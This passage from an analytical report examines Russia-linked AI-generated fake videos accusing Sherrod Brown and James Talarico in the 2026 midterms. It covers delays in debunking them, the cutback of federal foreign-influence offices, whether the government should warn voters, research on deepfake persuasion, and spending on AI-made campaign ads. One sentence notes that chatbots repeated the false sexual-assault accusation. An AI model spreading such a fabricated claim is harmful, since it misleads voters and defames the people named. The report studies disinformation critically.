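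The minimum times in the last column are based on the latest web capture linked in each article, so they are reliable only if Lead Stories didn't add those links after publication. The delay on the Brown clip is partly because Lead Stories started from the later @ROYALMRBADNEWS copy.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Calling the real Lewis was probably the hardest step to speed up, because the fact-checkers had to find the right man and wait for him to answer. The Gnida Project could be quicker because it mainly had to recognise a familiar pattern.

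Lead Stories also joined the Associated Press and five other newsrooms in tracking false claims about the midterms, according to Newsroom America. In the same week, while dealing with the Russian fakes, its small staff debunked a fake post in which Donald Trump supposedly declared victory and a story about destroyed ballots that began on a Facebook page categorised as "comedian".

### The public warning in 2024

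Federal agencies had been much more open during the 2024 election. On October 22, 2024, six days after the Walz video appeared and two weeks before election day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publicly blamed Russia for it. According to The Washington Times, the office said Russian actors had created and amplified the false material. The office cited "several indicators of manipulation" that fitted Russian tactics, but did not say what they were.

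Other warnings came faster. On October 25, 2024, the ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) blamed Russia for a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The video had begun to spread a day earlier.

A warning on the 2024 schedule could have told voters about the first Talarico post six days after it appeared, on October 26, 2026, the same day the Brown clip came out. CISA did not answer the Associated Press. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, a partisan newsletter article, reports finding no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA as of the night before the election. That covers nearly all the time in which a warning could have helped voters, but not the weeks after the election.

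### What happened to the federal offices

By then the Trump administration had closed or cut back the main offices that worked on foreign influence:

- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Bondi's memo said this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization".
- CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave the same month and began a review of its election work. Homeland Security officials said the agency had strayed from its mission.
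- Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office on foreign information manipulation in April 2025. Rubio said that it and its predecessor had spent millions of dollars on silencing Americans.
- Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that the ODNI would wind down its Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere. Gabbard's office called the centre redundant and accused the previous administration of using it to justify censorship.

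The last of these had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence in the 2024 election. Its loss probably made a quick public statement harder in 2026, because several agencies normally have to agree on the evidence and the wording. But it can't fully explain the silence, because the agencies were still collecting intelligence on Russian activity and described that activity to Congress in a classified report shortly before the election.

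Sen. Mark Warner and Rep. Jim Himes had asked the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, for the briefing on Russian misinformation against Democrats (Landay, 2026, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). Secrecy rules limited what they could tell reporters, but the two Democrats said their access to intelligence had improved under Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). So the government was still sharing its findings with Congress, but voters heard about them only from two members of the party Russia was targeting.

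Landay also notes that Trump had eased sanctions on Russia in the preceding weeks and increased pressure on Ukraine. A president seeking a deal with Moscow might not want his agencies to accuse it of interference, but no official is known to have given this as a reason. The agencies may also have lacked the staff to examine the videos in time, or considered the influence campaign less urgent than an attack on voting systems.

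### Should the government warn voters?

The main argument for public warnings is that outside researchers can see which accounts share a video, but intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages or payment records. A government statement also gives local news outlets firm information to report, and it can help people whose names are used in a video find out who is behind it. Such a statement could have helped considerably in the Brown case, because very few people did the work behind the public attribution.

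A warning in 2026 might have been especially persuasive, because a Trump appointee who said that Russia was smearing Democrats would have been speaking against his own party's interest. In 2024 the ODNI served a Democratic administration whose vice president was running for president, so a sceptical Republican could dismiss its defence of Walz as partisan.

But critics have good reasons to distrust such a power. An administration could dismiss a true and damaging story as foreign propaganda shortly before a vote, and secrecy would make the claim hard to check. Fifty-one former intelligence officials wrote in October 2020 that the release of emails attributed to Hunter Biden had the classic marks of a Russian operation. News organisations later authenticated many of the emails, and no evidence emerged that Russia was behind their release. The signatories no longer held office, and the intelligence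 director at the time disagreed with them, but the case shows how a confident-sounding judgement about a source can mislead voters about the material.

The censorship objection applies more strongly to private requests that a platform remove posts than to public warnings, which remove no posts and leave people free to disagree. In 2020, CISA passed reports of false election posts to social media companies, and two states and several users sued over this and other government contacts. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the contacts were lawful. The administration could have ended the private requests and kept the warnings.

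Warnings can also damage trust in the election. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2020 that fear of this had helped hold back the Obama administration's response to Russian interference in 2016. If agencies start debunking individual fakes, voters may also take silence about the next accusation as a sign that it is true. Agencies can reduce that risk by explaining in advance which cases they will comment on, but they can't investigate every rumour about a candidate.

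Finally, a warning spreads the story it is meant to stop. This was a weak reason to stay silent about the Talarico videos, since posts with the accusation had at least 1.3 million views within three days. It was a much better reason for the Jackson newscast, which no named researcher had attributed to Russia. Most of the people who heard about that newscast might have first learned of it from a federal announcement, had there been one.

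## What is known about the effect on voters

Sherrod Brown and James Talarico both won on November 3, 2026. Nobody has published a measurement of how many voters in Ohio or Texas saw the fake videos, believed them or changed their vote because of them. The closest research suggests that most such messages change few votes in a general election, but no study in it tested a false accusation of sexual assault released days before the vote.

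### The results in Ohio and Texas

In Ohio, Brown led Jon Husted 48.5 percent to 46.6 percent when CNN called the race with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026). In Texas, Talarico beat Ken Paxton with 60 percent of the vote, according to *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026). These are election-night figures, so the final margins may differ.

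The election results show that the videos didn't defeat either candidate, but not how many votes each lost because of them. Measuring that would require knowing what the margins would have been without the videos, which nobody can observe. Without the clip, Brown's lead of 1.9 points might have been 2.5, or it might have been 1.5 if news of a Russian smear won him some sympathy.

Many other factors affected both races. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that the collapse in Donald Trump's popularity mattered most in Ohio. Democrats also took Republican seats in North Carolina and South Carolina that night, which suggests a national swing. In Texas, some moderate Republicans were uneasy about Paxton's history of scandals.

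A false rumour that Talarico was in a mental hospital had also spread earlier that month. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reports that 605 copied or near-identical posts helped spread it, though the analysis it describes found no independent proof of coordination. If his support had dropped in late October, it would have been very hard to tell whether the videos or the rumour had caused it.

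Ohioans had been voting for more than two weeks when the Brown clip appeared, but comparing those who voted before it with those who voted after would reveal little about its effect. Early voters differ from later ones in age, party and other ways, and a gap between the two groups would mostly reflect those differences.

### What polls can and cannot detect

No pollster appears to have asked voters in either state whether they had seen or believed the accusations. The closest survey is a March 2026 Marist University poll in which 85 percent of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The poll measured general worry about fakes, and people who worry about them can still believe a particular one.

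Ordinary election polls are too small to detect a small change in opinion. If two polls each question 800 voters, a candidate's share can differ by almost five points between them by chance alone. Each poll would need about 20,000 respondents to distinguish a one-point change from chance. Even then, the polls would show only that opinion had changed between the two dates, not why.

A better study would follow the same people through the campaign and record which of them had the video in their feeds. X could supply the record of who was shown the video. Neither X nor the states know how those users voted, since the states' public records show only whether a person voted. Researchers would need volunteers willing to share their account details and answer a survey.

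### From views to votes

The most-viewed Talarico post had more than 1.3 million views by October 23, equal to about 7 percent of the roughly 18.6 million registered voters Texas had in November 2024. The share of Texas voters who saw the post must be smaller, because the count includes repeat views, views from outside Texas and perhaps bots.

The table below works through the remaining steps. Only the first number comes from a report, and all the other assumptions are invented.

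| Step | Cautious assumption | Left | Generous assumption | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported views | – | 1,300,000 | – | 1,300,000 |
| Views by real people | 80% | 1,040,000 | 100% | 1,300,000 |
| Different people | Two views each | 520,000 | One view each | 1,300,000 |
| Texans who voted after seeing it | 20% | 104,000 | 50% | 650,000 |
| Took in the accusation | 50% | 52,000 | 100% | 650,000 |
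| Leaned to Talarico but could still change | 5% | 2,600 | 20% | 130,000 |
| Believed it and switched to Paxton | 20% | 520 | 50% | 65,000 |

Each voter who switches from Talarico to Paxton reduces Talarico's margin by two votes, so 520 switchers reduce it by 1,040. If 8 million people voted, roughly the Texas turnout in the 2022 midterms, that is about 0.01 percentage points. The generous estimate, which uses the same view count, is 130,000 votes, or 1.6 points, 125 times as large.

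Neither answer is close to a 20-point margin, but the lead in Ohio was 1.9 points. If 4 million people voted, about the state's turnout in 2022, that lead is 76,000 votes, and 38,000 voters switching sides would have erased it. The generous assumptions are implausible, particularly that half the viewers of a post on a worldwide platform voted in one state. But they show that the view count alone can't rule out a decisive effect in a close race.

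The calculation also leaves out several factors. Other posts carried the accusation, chatbots repeated it, and people who never saw the video may have heard about it from a friend. Some voters may have stayed home rather than switching candidates, which reduces a candidate's margin by one vote instead of two. Others may have seen the denial along with the video.

The share of viewers who could still change their minds is the hardest number to guess. People who follow partisan accounts that attack Democrats are more likely to see such a video, and they were probably never going to vote for Talarico.

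### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

That pattern was strong in the best-known study of an earlier Russian operation, published by Gregory Eady and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign and linked the answers to posts that had appeared in respondents' Twitter feeds, looking for those from accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's troll factory.

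One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian posts, and people who identified strongly as Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

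This is good evidence that a large view count does not mean many changed votes. But a sample of that size can miss a small effect, and the researchers could only compare people who happened to see different amounts of the posts. They also studied a steady flow of partisan posts over many months, and a single shocking accusation could affect someone unmoved by a hundred ordinary posts. In October 2026, the candidates had two weeks or less to answer such an accusation.

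Research on Storm-1516's network has focused more on how it produces propaganda than on the effect on votes. In *Generative Propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill, Patrick Warren and colleagues at Clemson studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site linked to John Mark Dougan. After the site began using generative AI to rewrite articles in September 2023, it published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects.

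The researchers also ran a survey experiment in which Americans read articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, so an operation can use AI to increase its output without making each article less convincing. The finding applies only loosely to the October videos, because the participants read text and because agreeing with an article is very different from changing a vote.

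### Experiments with fake scandals

Fake videos of politicians can deceive people. In a study of 5,750 Americans, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed some participants deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals and gave others the same scandals as text or audio. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but the text and audio deceived people at similar rates.

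If that holds for the October fakes, the accusation mattered more than the quality of the video, which would help explain why the operators were content with a rough synthetic witness. But the participants were shown the fake and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas a user on X may scroll past, read a sceptical reply or forget the clip by election day. The videos they saw also showed Warren herself, while the Talarico clips showed a stranger making a claim about the candidate. Such a claim gives viewers less direct "evidence" but is harder to disprove from the candidate's public record.

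People who believe a story do not necessarily change their vote. In a 2018 article, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and reported nine more that they ran themselves. Their best estimate of the average persuasive effect in a general election was zero, because most voters already know which party they prefer. Some messages persuaded voters long before the election, but the effect usually faded before people voted.

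Those campaigns mostly made ordinary arguments about candidates, and sexual misconduct is more serious than a disagreement over taxes. Scott Basinger's 2013 study of real scandals involving House members since the 1970s found an average loss of around five percentage points of the vote. Those scandals generally had named sources and coverage from established news outlets. The October fakes had neither, so five points is better treated as a rough upper benchmark than as an estimate of their effect.

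### Whether corrections undo the harm

Corrections usually improve people's knowledge of the facts. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain for a 2021 article in *PNAS* and found that they reduced false beliefs in all four countries. Most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. The Talarico videos appeared about that long before election day.

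A false claim can affect how people feel about a candidate even after it is corrected. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson gave participants a false report that a congressional candidate had taken money from a convicted felon, and corrected it immediately for some of them. They accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never read the claim. A voter could similarly accept that the real Zyon Lewis never accused Talarico but still feel vaguely uneasy about Talarico.

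In three experiments published in *Communications Psychology*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and warned some beforehand that it was a deepfake. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The experiments were fairly small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that their framing of the task produced part of the result.

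This result is evidence against labelling a fake instead of removing it, but it is weaker evidence about how the videos of Brown and Talarico affected voters. Participants in the experiment knew nothing else about the person in the video, while voters in Ohio had known Brown for decades. The video in the experiment may also have been harder to discount because it showed a confession, which is stronger evidence than an accusation.

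All these experiments also made sure that participants saw the correction, which many people who saw the October fakes probably never did.

### AI-made ads from American campaigns

American campaigns paid openly for far more AI-made material than Storm-1516 is known to have aimed at these two races. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million in spending. By early September, the total was 164 ads and just under $80 million, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the total had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million by October 11, compared with less than $50,000 in spending in the 2024 campaigns.

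The final figure was higher, at $187 million. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits that total to Poynter and attributes 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The 90 percent may be a share of spending instead. In the October count, Republicans and their allies accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the money, so their share of ads would have had to rise very fast to reach 90 percent.

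These totals are estimates of a broad category. The project looks for disclaimers and news reports, and its staff flag ads that seem to contain AI images, so it misses ads that use AI unobtrusively. It also counts ads that use AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so the total doesn't measure spending on deepfakes. One of the deepfakes among them, from Paxton's campaign, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented monologue about God and gender. More than 70 percent of the ads in the October count had no disclaimer about AI.

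At an assumed rate of $30 per thousand showings, 1.3 million showings of a campaign ad would cost $39,000. The average AI-made ad in the October count was backed by about $620,000, enough for about 20 million showings at that rate. The most-viewed Talarico post was a small part, by volume, of the AI-made material in circulation.

The number of AI campaign ads doesn't show how much they influenced voters. Viewers know that a campaign ad comes from someone who wants the candidate to lose, but the Russia-linked videos with the fake witness and the fake newscast hid that. No one has shown what effect the ads had. Dale Leal (2026) wrote on October 24, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that their electoral impact was yet to be seen. The election results alone can't measure the effect of either the ads or the Russia-linked videos.

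Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that an ad can influence voters even when they recognise it as AI. He also worries that some will decide "I'm not going to believe anything". Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found some support for that concern in a 2020 experiment with 2,005 people in Britain. A deepfake of Barack Obama left more participants uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In Texas, such doubt could have protected Talarico from the fake witness, but also have made voters doubt the real Lewis when he said the video was false.
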